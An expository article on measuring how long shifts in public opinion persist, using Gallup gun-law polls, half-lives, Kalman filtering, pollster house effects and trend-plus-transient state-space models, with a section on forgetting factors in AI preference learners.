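# Estimating the persistence of opinion shocks with state-space time-series models

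## What an opinion shock is and what it means for one to last

An opinion shock is a change in a population's true level of an attitude that a model did not predict from past data. Some shocks fade within weeks, while others change opinion permanently. Researchers estimate how long shocks last with state-space models, which use one equation to describe how the public's true opinion, which is hidden, changes over time and another to describe how polls measure it with error. The estimates help people judge whether a new poll result reflects a temporary change in opinion. They may also help designers of AI systems that learn what people value from feedback choose how fast a system discards what it learned earlier.

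### A jump in a poll

Gallup, an American polling company, has asked the same question since 1990: should the laws covering the sale of firearms be more strict, less strict or kept as they are now? In October 2021, 52% of adults chose "more strict". In May 2022 gunmen killed ten people at a grocery store in Buffalo, New York, and 21 at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The next poll ran from 1 to 20 June, and Gallup's *Public Pressure for Gun Legislation Up After Shootings* reported a figure of 66%. By October it was down to 57%, according to Gallup's *Diminished Majority Supports Stricter Gun Laws In U.S.*

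A jump of this kind can be sampling error, a reaction that will fade, a lasting change, or any mixture of them.

Polls have sampling error because they reach only a small part of the public. The 2015 poll sampled 1,015 adults, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Poll shows more Americans want stricter gun laws*. In a simple random sample of that size, a reading near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the difference between two such readings has a standard error of about 2.2. Two polls of an unchanged public will differ by more than 4.3 points about one time in twenty. Pollsters also weight answers to match the population, which widens the margin somewhat. If the 2022 samples were of similar size, the 14-point rise was more than six standard errors, and chance cannot explain it. Chance could explain all the changes since 2023. *Gallup: 56% favor stricter gun laws*,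 from the news site FingerLakes1.com (2026), reported 56% in 2023 and 2024, 60% in 2025 and 56% in 2026.

The usual reading is that most of the 2022 rise was a reaction that faded. Gallup noted that calls for tougher gun control have peaked after prominent mass shootings and fallen back as the memory receded. Stanford's *Overall Policy Direction*, a review of 18 national surveys from June 2022 to October 2025, likewise treats mid-2022 as a temporary spike above a stable level.

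How much of the rise lasted is harder to settle, because it depends on where opinion would have stood without the shootings, which no poll measures. Five of the 14 points remained in October 2022 if the baseline is the 52% of October 2021, but none remained if it is the 57% of 2020. Congress also passed a gun law in June 2022, and Gallup could not tell how much it had affected the October answers. Since the question is about laws stricter than the present ones, a new law can lower the figure even if people still want the same laws as before.

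Two earlier cases in Gallup's record show the same difficulty. The table gives the percentage in favour of stricter laws.

| Shooting | Last reading before | First reading after | Next October | October after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandy Hook, December 2012 | 43 (October 2011) | 58 | 49 | 47 |
| Parkland, February 2018 | 60 (October 2017) | 67 | 61 | 64 |
| Buffalo and Uvalde, May 2022 | 52 (October 2021) | 66 | 57 | 56 |

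Each time, more than half of the rise had gone by the next October. How much of the Parkland rise faded depends on the baseline. Measured from 60%, a reading taken in the days after the Las Vegas massacre, 6 of the 7 points were gone in seven months. Measured from the 55% of October 2016, half of the rise remained. The later increase to 64% followed two more mass shootings, in El Paso and Dayton in August 2019, so a new shock arrived before it was clear where opinion would settle after the old one.

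The level beneath the spikes has moved slowly but a long way. The share of people answering "more strict" fell from 78% in 1990 to 43% in 2011 and was back up to 67% in March 2018. Short-lived reactions around a fixed average would not produce that path. Burton and Radcliffe (2026), in *Why the assault weapons debate isn't going anywhere*, describe a public that has hardly shifted on gun regulation in decades. That description fits the most common answer, which has been "more strict" in every year except 2011, but not the changes in its share.

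### Shocks and their impulse responses

Let x(t) be the level of opinion on day t, and let u(t) be the shock on that day, which is the part of x(t) that the model could not forecast the day before. What counts as a shock therefore depends on the model. If support for a policy rises every winter, the rise is a shock only in a model that leaves out the season. Sampling error is not a shock, because it affects the poll but not opinion. The Kalman filter separates shocks from sampling error by updating an estimate of true opinion with each new poll.

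If u(t) had been one point higher and every other shock the same, opinion h days later would have been higher by some amount ψ(h). The impulse response is the list of these amounts for h = 0, 1, 2 and so on. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), which applies the idea to inflation, writes the response as the derivative of the later level with respect to the shock, with ψ(0) = 1. The persistence of the shock at h days is ψ(h), the share of the shock that remains.

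Three simple processes cover the range. The first is white noise, in which opinion on each day is a fixed average plus that day's shock:

x(t) = average + u(t)

Here ψ(h) is zero from the next day on. Opinion does change, but each change is gone by the following day.

In a first-order autoregression, opinion keeps a fixed fraction φ of yesterday's distance from its average. With c(t) for that distance,

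c(t) = φc(t − 1) + u(t), where φ lies between 0 and 1.

Replacing c(t − 1) by its own equation, and then c(t − 2) by its own, and so on, gives

c(t) = u(t) + φu(t − 1) + φ²u(t − 2) + φ³u(t − 3) + …

A shock from h days ago has weight ψ(h) = φ^h in today's opinion. Opinion drifts back towards its average, quickly at first and then more slowly, unless new shocks push it away.

A random walk is what remains when φ equals 1:

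m(t) = m(t − 1) + u(t)

In a random walk, today's level is yesterday's level plus a shock. Each shock persists in full, so ψ(h) equals 1 at every horizon, and the level has no average to return to. The best forecast for next year is therefore today's level.

The half-life of a shock is the time until half of it has gone. For the autoregression it solves φ^h = 0.5, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

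half-life = ln(0.5) / ln(φ)

The half-life of a shock is 13.5 days when φ = 0.95 a day and 69 days when φ = 0.99. The table shows how much of a shock remains in each process.

| Process | After 7 days | After 30 days | After 100 days | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | under a day |
| Autoregression, φ = 0.95 | 70% | 21% | 0.6% | 13.5 days |
| Autoregression, φ = 0.99 | 93% | 74% | 37% | 69 days |
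| Random walk | 100% | 100% | 100% | infinite |

Raising a daily φ from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies the half-life by about five. The half-life becomes even more sensitive to φ as φ approaches 1, and at 0.999 it is almost two years. φ can only be interpreted with its unit of time, since a φ of 0.95 per day describes the same rate of decay as a φ of about 0.70 per week.

Another measure of persistence is the variance of the series divided by the variance of its shocks. Fiorentini and Sentana proposed this ratio in 1998, and *A unified theory for ARMA models with varying coefficients* (2021) discusses it. For white noise the ratio is 1, its lowest possible value. For the autoregression it is 1/(1 − φ²), which is about 10 when φ is 0.95 and about 50 when φ is 0.99. For a random walk it is infinite, because shocks accumulate without limit.

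A half-life describes the whole course of a shock only when the decay is geometric, meaning that the same fraction of what remains disappears each day. With more than one lag in the autoregression, the half-life formula is an approximation, as *Quantitative Methods in Finance* points out. A half-life can also mislead badly when one event has both a fading and a lasting effect. Suppose opinion jumps by 10 points, of which 4 are permanent and 6 fade with φ = 0.95. The fading part has a half-life of 13.5 days, but the whole jump takes 35 days to halve. If 5 or more of the 10 points were permanent, the half-life of the jump would be infinite, however fast the rest disappeared.

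Two polls can establish little about how long a shock lasts, as Gallup's 2022 readings show. With October 2021 as the baseline, 5 points of the 14-point rise, or 36%, remained about 123 days after the June poll. If the decay was geometric, φ was 0.992 a day and the half-life was 83 days. But the 5 points have a margin of error of 4.3 points, so even if the 14-point rise were exact, the half-life could be anywhere from four weeks to seven months. With the 2020 baseline, none of the rise remained, so there is no half-life to compute.

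### Systems that learn values and forget

A value learner is a system that infers what people value from their choices, ratings or other feedback. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) uses "value learning" to mean deriving explicit specifications of values from human demonstrations. A more common kind of value learner is the reward model, which developers train on people's judgements of which of two answers is better and then use to adjust a language model. Most such methods treat all feedback as evidence about one fixed set of preferences. If preferences have changed since people gave the feedback, the old judgements look like noise and count as much as the new ones.

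The two standard remedies are a forgetting factor and a sliding window. With a forgetting factor λ, a number below 1, the learner multiplies the weight of old data by λ at each step, so feedback from h steps ago has weight λ^h. The learner then relies on roughly the last 1/(1 − λ) observations, a number called its memory length. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) used this method to train a language model on simulated preferences that drifted over 100 time steps, with a factor of 0.95 in several experiments. With a sliding window, which is cruder, the learner gives equal weight to the most recent observations, up to a fixed number, and none to older ones. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) analysed both remedies for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees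 only that option's reward.

Choosing λ or the window length requires an assumption about how values change. Suppose two learners receive the same amount of feedback each day, one with λ = 0.95 and the other with λ = 0.99. If opinion rises by 10 points and stays there, after 30 days of new feedback the first learner's estimate has risen by 7.9 points and the second's by only 2.6. If the same shift fades with a half-life of 13.5 days, the first learner's estimate still rises by 3.8 points before falling back, and the second's by 1.4. A short memory therefore helps only when changes last, and even when opinion is stable it makes the estimate noisier because it uses fewer observations. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) describes the same trade-off for windows and proves that, for one widely used algorithm, no window length achieves the best possible guarantee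 even when the world changes at most once.

Research on human values in general does not settle how long a learner's memory should be. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) says that the values of a whole society change over years, decades or even centuries, which would favour a very long memory. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) adds that people make short-term compromises and tend to return to their values later. It gives the example of an employee who values openness but, on a manager's instructions, withholds information from a client during a negotiation. A learner whose memory covered only those weeks would estimate that the employee cares little for openness. Preferences about a chatbot's answers may change much faster, and at different rates. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, object that windows and discounting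 forget everything at one rate, whereas a user who comes to prefer detailed answers to concise ones still wants them to be accurate.

In theory, the choice of forgetting factor depends on an assumption about how much preferences move. Son and colleagues derive their error guarantee for a factor of 1 − √(B/(dT)), where T is the number of time steps, d is the number of parameters in the model and B is an upper limit on the total movement of preferences over the period. Quadrupling B halves the memory length. The theorem assumes that B is known, but for real human values it isn't. B also covers movement in every direction, so a preference that shifts and then returns counts twice as much toward the limit as one that shifts and stays. The choice of factor may not always matter much. In one of their simulations, final accuracy was about the same for any factor from 0.5 to 0.9. But preferences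 in that simulation moved only once and never returned, so no factor could lose accuracy by following a temporary reaction.

Public opinion series go back decades, and a half-life estimated from them looks like the number that the designer of a value learner would otherwise have to guess. If half of a typical change in opinion is gone after 69 days, the designer might be tempted to count feedback from 69 days ago half as much as feedback from today. The two formulas have the same form, since the weight of old feedback halves after ln(0.5)/ln(λ) steps and the half-life of an opinion shock is ln(0.5)/ln(φ). With daily steps, a half-life of 13.5 days would give λ = 0.95, and one of 69 days would give λ = 0.99.

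However, one half-life measures how long a change in opinion lasts, and the other measures how long a piece of evidence keeps counting. Inferring the second from the first gives odd results at the extremes. Shocks to a random walk have an infinite half-life, which implies λ = 1 and a learner that never forgets, even though old observations of a random walk reveal less and less about its present value. Shocks to white noise are gone in a day, which implies a learner that discards yesterday's feedback, even though every past observation is as good a guide to the fixed average as today's.

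## Separating real opinion change from polling error

Nobody can estimate how long an opinion shock lasts without first separating it from polling error. The simplest state-space model for this is the local level model:

y(t) = m(t) + e(t)

m(t) = m(t − 1) + u(t)

The poll reading on day t, y(t), is the true level of opinion, m(t), plus the poll's error, e(t). The true level follows a random walk with shocks u(t). Errors and shocks both average zero, and each is independent of the other and of its own past. An error therefore affects only one reading, whereas a shock affects every reading from that day on. The model can tell them apart only by this difference. A high reading probably reflects a real rise in opinion if later readings stay high, and polling error if they fall back.

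The weight an estimate should give a new poll depends on the signal-to-noise ratio q, the variance of u(t) divided by the variance of e(t). When q is zero, opinion never changes, and the best estimate is the simple average of all the polls, however old. If polls contain no error, the latest one measures current opinion exactly and older ones add nothing.

Researchers usually estimate the two variances by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed series most probable. In *The local level model*, Commandeur and Koopman (2007) did this for the logarithm of road deaths in Norway over 34 years. They estimated a variance of 0.0047 for changes in the level and 0.0033 for noise, so the ratio of the two, q, was about 1.4. The residuals, which are what the model leaves unexplained, passed every test. Monthly figures for British drivers killed or seriously injured fitted less well.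 With a fixed level, residuals in neighbouring months had a correlation of 0.70. Allowing the level to move cut this to 0.01, but residuals twelve months apart still had a correlation of 0.54, because casualties rise every winter and the model has no seasonal component. Such patterns in the residuals are a sign that the local level model is too simple for a series.

A poll's sample size gives a first estimate of its error variance. If p per cent of n respondents choose an answer, the sampling variance is p(100 − p)/n, which is 2.5 when 50% of 1,000 respondents choose it.

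### One update of the Kalman filter

The Kalman filter carries an estimate of opinion and the variance of that estimate from one day to the next, and it updates both with each new poll.

1. Predict. A random walk has no preferred direction, so today's forecast is yesterday's estimate. Its variance, P, is yesterday's variance plus the variance of one day's shock.
2. Compare. Subtract the forecast from the poll reading to get the gap.
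3. Weight. Compute the gain, K = P/(P + R), where R is the error variance of the poll.
4. Update. The new estimate is the forecast plus K times the gap, and its variance is (1 − K)P.

Suppose the forecast is 50% with a variance of 0.52 (a standard error of about 0.7 points). A poll of 1,000 people gives 53%, with a sampling variance of 2.5. The gain is 0.52/(0.52 + 2.5) = 0.17. The filter moves the estimate by 0.17 × 3 = 0.5 points, to 50.5%, and the variance falls to 0.43.

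If daily shocks have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, they add 0.09 to the variance each day, which brings the forecast variance back to 0.52 by the next morning. Another poll of 1,000 people would then have the same gain. With one such poll a day, the gain stays at 0.17, a value that depends only on q. The gain is higher after a gap in polling or when the sample is larger. After ten days without a poll, the forecast variance would be 1.33, and the next poll of 1,000 people would have a gain of 0.35. A poll of 4,000 people taken without a gap would have a gain of 0.45.

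Days without polls need no special method. Durbin (2004) explains in *Introduction to state space time series analysis* that the filter sets the gain to zero on those days, so the estimate stays the same while its variance grows. Forecasting applies the same calculation to the days after the last poll.

A filter with a gain of 0.17 makes a sudden change in opinion look gradual. If opinion jumps from 50% to 53% and stays there, each daily poll closes about 17% of the remaining gap, so the estimate covers half the distance in four days and nine-tenths of it in about two weeks. If opinion stays at 50% but one poll reads 53% by chance and all later ones read 50%, the estimate rises by half a point. That error then shrinks by 17% a day, with a half-life of just under four days. The half-life comes from the filter, since opinion never moved, so persistence measured from a filtered line may reflect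 the filter rather than opinion.

### Filtering and smoothing

Filtering estimates opinion on a given day from the polls up to that day, while smoothing also uses later polls. Durbin's version of smoothing runs the Kalman filter forward through the whole series, then works backwards from the last day, revising each estimate using the later polls.

In the example, the filter estimated opinion at 50.5% on the day of the 53% poll. Smoothing revises that estimate using later polls. The estimate rises to 50.9% if the next day's poll is also 53%, and falls to 50.4% if the next day's poll is 50%. A historian who wants to know whether a past jump was real should therefore use smoothed estimates, but someone who has to act today can only use the filtered estimate because later polls aren't available yet.

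Political scientists have used these methods for decades. Beck (1990), in *Estimating Dynamic Models Using Kalman Filtering*, showed how to put models with measurement error into state-space form and applied them to presidential approval, including periods with missing data. *Measurement Models for Time Series Analysis* tested the approach on simulated data with varying amounts of random error and found it superior to ordinary regression. Green, Gerber and De Boef (1999), in *Tracking opinion over time*, recommended Kalman filtering and smoothing to survey researchers. They listed four uses: distinguishing sampling error from true change, combining surveys to estimate opinion more precisely at a given time, filling gaps in the data with estimates that have a stated uncertainty, and forecasting. In their examples, mostly about which party Americans identify with, the methods greatly reduced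 sampling error.

Green and Gerber also released a program called Samplemiser, which Gallup tried in February 2006. Measured approval of President George W. Bush had fallen from 42% in a 6–9 February poll to 39% in a 9–12 February poll. The program put the later figure at 41%, according to pollster Mark Blumenthal's Mystery Pollster post *Gallup & The Samplemiser*. A plain average of the last three polls also gave 41%. Unlike the plain average, the program accounts for sample sizes, the time between polls and any long-term trend, and gives a margin of error.

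Mystery Pollster (2006) also reported an objection that such routines sometimes smooth out real change. This is true of any filter with a gain below 1, because it at first treats part of every real movement as error. Later polls correct the estimate if the movement lasts, but if it fades within a few days, there may be no later polls to confirm it, and it may barely change the estimate. Smoothing can therefore make opinion look steadier than it was, and it hides short-lived shocks more than lasting ones.

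### House effects and the 2004 Australian election

Media polls are usually too small for a comparison of two polls to reveal a modest change in opinion. Jackman (2005), in *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign*, calculated that each poll would need about 65,000 respondents to have a 95% chance of detecting a change of one percentage point at the 95% confidence level. For an even chance at the 90% level, each would need about 13,500. Most media polls had between 1,000 and 1,500 respondents, and their chance of detecting a one-point change was below one in ten. A four-point change is easier to detect, requiring about 4,000 respondents per poll for a 95% chance and 1,200 for an even chance.

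Jackman addressed this problem by pooling polls of the 2004 Australian federal election. Five firms published 66 polls, with more than 72,000 interviews, between mid-June and the election on 9 October. He estimated the governing Coalition's share of the two-party-preferred vote, which counts minor-party supporters for either the Coalition or Labor, whichever they prefer.

The polls' readings ran from 42% to 54%, wider than the range of actual results in the 22 elections from 1949 to 2001. Differences between firms accounted for 41% of the variation. Pollsters differ in how they contact people, whom they sample, how they weight the answers and how they word the questions. Each firm tends to keep its own procedures, so its errors tend to recur. A firm's systematic error is called its house effect.

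In the notation used above, Jackman's model for a poll by firm j on day t is

y = m(t) + d(j) + e

m(t) = m(t − 1) + u(t)

where d(j) is the house effect and the variance of e comes from the poll's sample size. The random walk runs for 114 days. Jackman let it start anywhere between 40% and 60% and allowed the standard deviation of the daily shocks to be anything up to one point. The 66 polls are fewer than the 114 daily levels, but the random walk ties each day to its neighbours, so days without a poll get an estimate from the days around them. Jackman described the model as essentially a Kalman filter and fitted it by simulation. The daily estimates are smoothed ones, because each draws on polls from before and after.

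Polls alone cannot determine both the level of opinion and the house effects. If every daily level were two points higher and every house effect two points lower, the model would predict the same poll readings, so no number of polls could distinguish the two versions. Jackman resolved this by requiring the random walk to end at the Coalition's election result, 52.74%. With that endpoint fixed, the model can use the polls to estimate how far each firm was from the truth.

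The table gives the estimated house effects in percentage points, where a minus sign means that the firm underestimated the Coalition.

| Firm | Main method | House effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACNielsen | Telephone | −1.1 | −2.8 to 0.6 |
| ANU/ninemsn | Online, self-selected | −5.7 | −7.3 to −4.2 |
| Galaxy | Telephone | 0.1 | −2.0 to 1.8 |
| Newspoll | Telephone | −2.9 | −4.6 to −1.2 |
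| Roy Morgan | Face to face | −4.9 | −6.6 to −3.2 |

The largest errors came from the online and face-to-face polls, although Jackman cautioned that sampling and weighting may matter more than how people answer. Part of the error came from how firms allocated supporters of minor parties. Newspoll's house effect was only −1.4 points when Jackman used first preferences, which need no allocation.

With these errors removed, Coalition support appears fairly stable over the campaign. It rose from 50.6% when the government announced the election on 29 August to a peak of 52.8% (95% interval 51.0% to 54.5%) on 16 September, then hardly changed. Jackman put the probability that the Coalition gained support over the campaign at 0.977. The parties' formal policy launches had no visible effect. First-preference support for the Coalition rose more, from a low of 42.3% in mid-August to 46.7% at the election.

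Pooling the polls made the estimates more precise, but not precise enough to detect small shocks. In the second-last week, when polls were frequent, the 95% intervals were at most 3.5 points wide, about as precise as a daily poll of 3,000 people. By Jackman's sample-size figures, 3,000 people a day is too few to detect a one-point change between two days.

During a campaign there is no election result to anchor the model, so forecasters need another constraint. They often assume that the house effects average zero. Jackman made this assumption in a version written before the election, but once the result was known, the five house effects turned out to average −2.8 points. The assumption would have lowered every daily estimate by 2.8 points and put the Coalition just below 50% on election day, when it won clearly. Forecasters can also carry house effects over from the previous election, but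 this works only if the firms' errors stay the same.

An error in the estimated level of support does less harm in measuring persistence than in forecasting. If every daily estimate is 2.8 points too low, the changes between days are still correct. It matters more that the model compares each polling firm with itself. For example, the ANU/ninemsn poll began daily publication on 12 September, when Coalition support was close to its peak. Its readings were almost six points too low on average, so its arrival would have pushed a plain average of all polls down while opinion was steady or rising.

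Silver Bulletin, Nate Silver's newsletter, adjusts its current polling averages for house effects without using election results. It compares each firm with the others and removes a share of the difference, nearly all of it for firms that poll very often and little for firms with one or two polls. It chooses how much weight to give recent polls by testing which settings best predict the next two weeks of polls. The adjustment reduces differences between firms, but an error that all firms share remains in both the average and the later polls used to test it.

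### Errors that sample size does not explain

Polls also have errors beyond sampling error and house effects. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr et al., 2018) compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 American state-level elections between 1998 and 2014, using only polls from the last three weeks before each election to limit the effect of changes in opinion. The root mean square error was 3.5 percentage points, about twice what most reported margins of error implied. The 95% confidence intervals contained the result for only 73% of polls in Senate races, 74% in races for governor and 88% in presidential races.

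Part of this error was common to all the polls of an election, about two points on average in either direction. The rest was extra variation from poll to poll. The factor of two summarizes those elections and should not be used as a constant in a filter. A reader commenting on the statistics blog post *Survey Statistics* (2026) pointed out that bias does not shrink as samples grow, and that large surveys of volunteers can be less accurate than small, careful ones. Gelman, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, agreed that treating the factor as a general rule is problematic. In the same discussion, researchers who had applied a similar method to 6,375 Senate polls from 1990 to 2022 reported a trend towards smaller but more uniform errors.

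Comparing polls with results has a weakness, because opinion can change between the poll and the vote. Tierney and Volfovsky (2023), in *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling*, dealt with this by running a random walk backwards from the election result. In their model, a poll measures the level of opinion on its own day plus an error shared by all the polls of that election. Its variance is

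p(1 − p)/n + τ²

where p is the expected reading as a proportion. The first term is sampling variance, and τ² is the excess. Because they add τ² instead of multiplying, a very large sample cannot reduce a poll's variance to nearly zero.

Tierney and Volfovsky compared their random-walk model with one that assumes no change in opinion and with the model of Shirani-Mehr and colleagues, which allows only a steady drift. In Pennsylvania in 2008, for example, many early polls showed strong Republican support, which later fell. As earlier polls were added to the data, the no-change model estimated that polls overstated Republican support, while the steady-drift model estimated that they overstated Democratic support. The random-walk estimate stayed about the same. Across all elections, the steady-drift model gave biases about 10% too extreme for presidential races and 25% too extreme for Senate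 races. For presidential polls, its estimates of excess error were two to three times as large as the random-walk model's. Some of what had looked like polling error was therefore real movement in opinion. Substantial error still remained, with presidential polls overstating Democratic support by about two points in 2016 and 2020.

The opposite mistake is to treat polling error as movement. In the worked update, if the true error variance of the poll is 5 instead of 2.5, the correct gain is 0.09 and the estimate should rise by 0.3 points instead of 0.5. A filter that uses only the sampling variance moves the estimate too far after every poll. Jackman's model also fixes the error variance at its sampling value, so it has to attribute any extra scatter to house effects or daily shocks. If it attributes the scatter to daily shocks, the estimates show short-lived changes in opinion that never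 happened.

Errors that all firms share are harder to correct, because comparing firms does not reveal them. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2022) found that national polls in the last two weeks of the 2020 presidential campaign missed the margin between the candidates by an average of 4.5 points, the largest error in 40 years. On average, the polls were 3.9 points too favourable to Joe Biden. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues stress that averaging any number of polls leaves such a shared bias unchanged, but add that a constant bias cancels out when measuring how much support has moved.

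A shared bias that changes over time does not cancel out. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues note that supporters of a candidate who is behind are less likely to answer polls. If a candidate has a bad week, the candidate's supporters may stop responding for a while and then start again. The polls would fall and recover even if nobody had changed their mind, which would look the same as an opinion shock that fades.

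The Economist's election forecasting model combines a random walk for opinion in each state with separate effects for the polling firm, interview method and population sampled. *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (Han, Gelman and Vehtari, 2025) describes a further error term that follows a first-order autoregression, so each disturbance to it fades. The term applies to only one of two groups of firms, divided by whether they correct for supporters of one party being less willing to respond. A temporary gap between the groups is therefore evidence that response rates changed and opinion did not. The 2024 version of the model replaced this term with an adjustment for polls sponsored by parties. Comparing the groups cannot identify an error that affects every firm equally, and Han and colleagues note that the size of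 such an error cannot be estimated from a single campaign's polls.

### Changes of method that look like shocks

Polling firms sometimes change their procedures partway through a series, which shifts their house effects. All five Australian firms told Jackman they had not done this during the 2004 campaign, but in the 2000 American presidential campaign, changes in weighting produced some large swings in the polls.

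When a polling firm permanently changes its method, its readings can move to a new level and stay there, which looks like a permanent opinion shock. Comparing them with other firms' polls can help distinguish the two. In 2017 the New Zealand firm Reid Research, which had relied on landline telephones, began taking a quarter of its sample online. *Time-varying house effects in New Zealand political polls* (2017) added a second house effect to a state-space model for only that firm's polls from 2017 onwards. The new method appeared to raise the National Party's reported vote by about 1.5 points, with a range of roughly 0 to 3, and to lower Labour's by about 1 point. The election forecast hardly changed because Reid Research was one firm among several. These estimates assume that the other firms' house effects stayed the same.

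When only one firm, such as Gallup, asks a question, its readings cannot be checked against another firm's. A change in its method can then look the same as a lasting change in opinion, unless the firm runs the old and new methods side by side for a time. Smith, in *Is There Real Opinion Change?*, reviewed the claim that measured opinion change is mostly noise and artefact. He concluded that variation in measurement often distorts attitude series, but that most opinion change is slow, steady and largely explicable. Slow change is easier to separate from sampling error because many polls record it, but it is also easier to confuse with gradual changes in how pollsters work.

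### A model in which every shock is permanent

The local level model cannot estimate a half-life, even with good polls and correct house effects, because its random walk makes every shock permanent by assumption. The ratio q measures how much opinion moves in each period relative to polling error, not whether the movements last.

Gallup's question on gun laws illustrates this. The calculation uses daily shocks with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, as in the worked example, polls of about 1,000 people, and a starting estimate of 52% in October 2021. By the June 2022 poll, eight months later, the forecast is so uncertain that the gain is 0.91. The poll's reading of 66% raises both the current estimate and the forecast for October to 64.7%. The October poll reads 57%, which lowers the estimate to 58.2%. The filter follows opinion reasonably well, but the model treats the changes as a permanent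 rise of 12.7 points and then an unrelated permanent fall of 6.5. It cannot represent them as a single reaction that faded by about half in four months.

If opinion moves for a day and only one poll records it, the model treats the movement as polling error. It attributes any change in the readings to either an error in a single poll or a permanent shock, so it cannot represent a reaction that takes weeks or months to fade.

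The residuals can show that a particular series violates the model's assumption that shocks are permanent. If reactions fade, the forecasts after an upward jump will be too high for several polls in a row, and tests like those of Commandeur and Koopman may detect the pattern. Measuring how fast the reactions fade requires a second component of opinion whose shocks can die away.

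## Splitting a series into lasting and fading change

Adding a second component to the local level model lets it represent reactions that die away:

y(t) = m(t) + c(t) + e(t)

m(t) = m(t − 1) + u(t)

c(t) = φc(t − 1) + v(t)

The true level of opinion is now the sum of a trend and a transient. The trend, m(t), is a random walk, so its shocks are permanent. The transient, c(t), is a first-order autoregression around zero, so its shocks v(t) fade. In the simplest version, u, v and the polling error e are independent of one another. Economists use the same model to separate growth from the business cycle, and they call the transient a "cycle" even when it has no regular rhythm.

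One event can move both the trend and the transient, and a single half-life then misdescribes how the shock fades. If a 10-point jump adds 3 points to the trend and 7 to the transient, and φ = 0.95 a day, then 3 + 7(0.95^t) points remain after t days. The whole shock takes 24 days to halve, compared with 13.5 days for the transient alone. The table compares this path with geometric decay that has the same 24-day half-life.

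| Days after the shock | Points left, 30% permanent | Points left, single half-life of 24 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| 24 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 60 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 0.6 |

For the first month, the two paths stay within 0.4 points of each other, which is far less than the error of an ordinary poll. An analyst with only a month of data could therefore report a half-life of 24 days that fits the data well but predicts later opinion poorly.

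### How the filter divides a surprise

With this model, the Kalman filter carries two hidden states, the trend and the transient. Each morning it forecasts the trend as yesterday's estimate and the transient as φ times yesterday's estimate. The sum is the forecast for the next poll. When the poll arrives, the filter divides the gap between reading and forecast using a separate gain for each state:

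K(m) = (P(m) + P(mc)) / S

K(c) = (P(c) + P(mc)) / S

S = P(m) + P(c) + 2P(mc) + R

P(m) and P(c) are the variances of the two forecasts, P(mc) is the covariance of their errors, and R is the error variance of the poll. S is the variance of the gap.

Suppose a daily series has one poll of 1,000 people each day. The trend moves in steps with a standard deviation of 0.05 points, and the transient has a standard deviation of 2 points and φ = 0.95. Once the filter has settled, P(m) is 0.590, P(c) is 1.482, P(mc) is −0.495 and S is 3.58. The gains are 0.026 for the trend and 0.28 for the transient. If a poll comes in 3 points above the forecast, the filter raises the trend by 0.08 points and the transient by 0.83, and treats the remaining 2.1 points as polling error.

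The covariance is negative because the polls measure only the sum of the two parts. If the estimate of the trend is too high, the estimate of the transient is probably too low.

The filter can therefore follow the level of opinion quickly but be slow to classify a change as permanent. Suppose opinion in this series jumps and stays at its new level, and every later poll is exactly right. The estimate of total opinion covers half the jump after two polls, but the estimate of the trend takes about five months. The filter at first assigns most of the jump to the transient, and corrects this only as the expected decline fails to appear. The delay is so long because daily trend steps in the model are typically about 0.05 points, which makes a sudden lasting jump of several points almost impossible.

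### What identifies the split

All these calculations take φ and the variances as known. To estimate them, a researcher has to find traces of each component in the polls, and the clearest place to look is the series of daily changes, y(t) − y(t − 1). The autocovariance at lag k is the covariance between one day's change and the change k days later. With V(u) for the variance of the trend steps and V(c) for the variance of the transient, the model implies

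variance: V(u) + 2V(c)(1 − φ) + 2R

lag 1: −V(c)(1 − φ)² − R

lag k, from 2 onwards: −V(c)(1 − φ)²φ^(k − 1)

Each component affects the autocovariance of daily changes differently. A polling error produces a rise one day and an equal fall the next, so it affects the autocovariance at lag 1 but not at later lags. A transient shock produces a rise followed by a small fall every day afterwards, which makes the autocovariance slightly negative at every lag. A trend step produces a single change, so it adds only to the variance.

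In principle, the variance and the autocovariances at lags 1 to 3 are then enough to determine all four parameters. Dividing the lag-3 autocovariance by the lag-2 autocovariance gives φ. Given φ, the lag-2 autocovariance gives V(c), the lag-1 autocovariance then gives R, and what remains of the variance gives V(u).

In the daily example, the variance of the changes is 5.4, and the autocovariances are −2.51 at lag 1, −0.0095 at lag 2 and −0.0090 at lag 3. Nearly all of the visible variation is polling error. Fading shows up at lag 2 as a correlation of about −0.002, which would take roughly 5,000 years of daily polls to distinguish from zero on its own. Maximum likelihood does far better because it combines all the lags, but the trend remains hard to measure. Its variance equals the variance of the changes plus twice the sum of all the autocovariances, which here is 5.4025 − 5.4000 = 0.0025.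 A 1% error in the variance of the changes would be more than twenty times the variance of the trend.

The components are easier to see in changes over longer periods. The variance of the change over k days is kV(u) + 2V(c)(1 − φ^k) + 2R, and only the trend's term, kV(u), keeps growing as k increases. The variance ratio divides this variance by k times the variance of a one-day change. The ratio is 1 at every horizon for a pure random walk, and it tends to zero as k increases if the series has no permanent part.

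| Days apart | From the trend | From the transient | From polling error | Total | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.08 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.4 | 0.070 |
| 365 | 0.9 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 13.9 | 0.007 |
| 3,650 | 9.1 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 22.1 | 0.001 |

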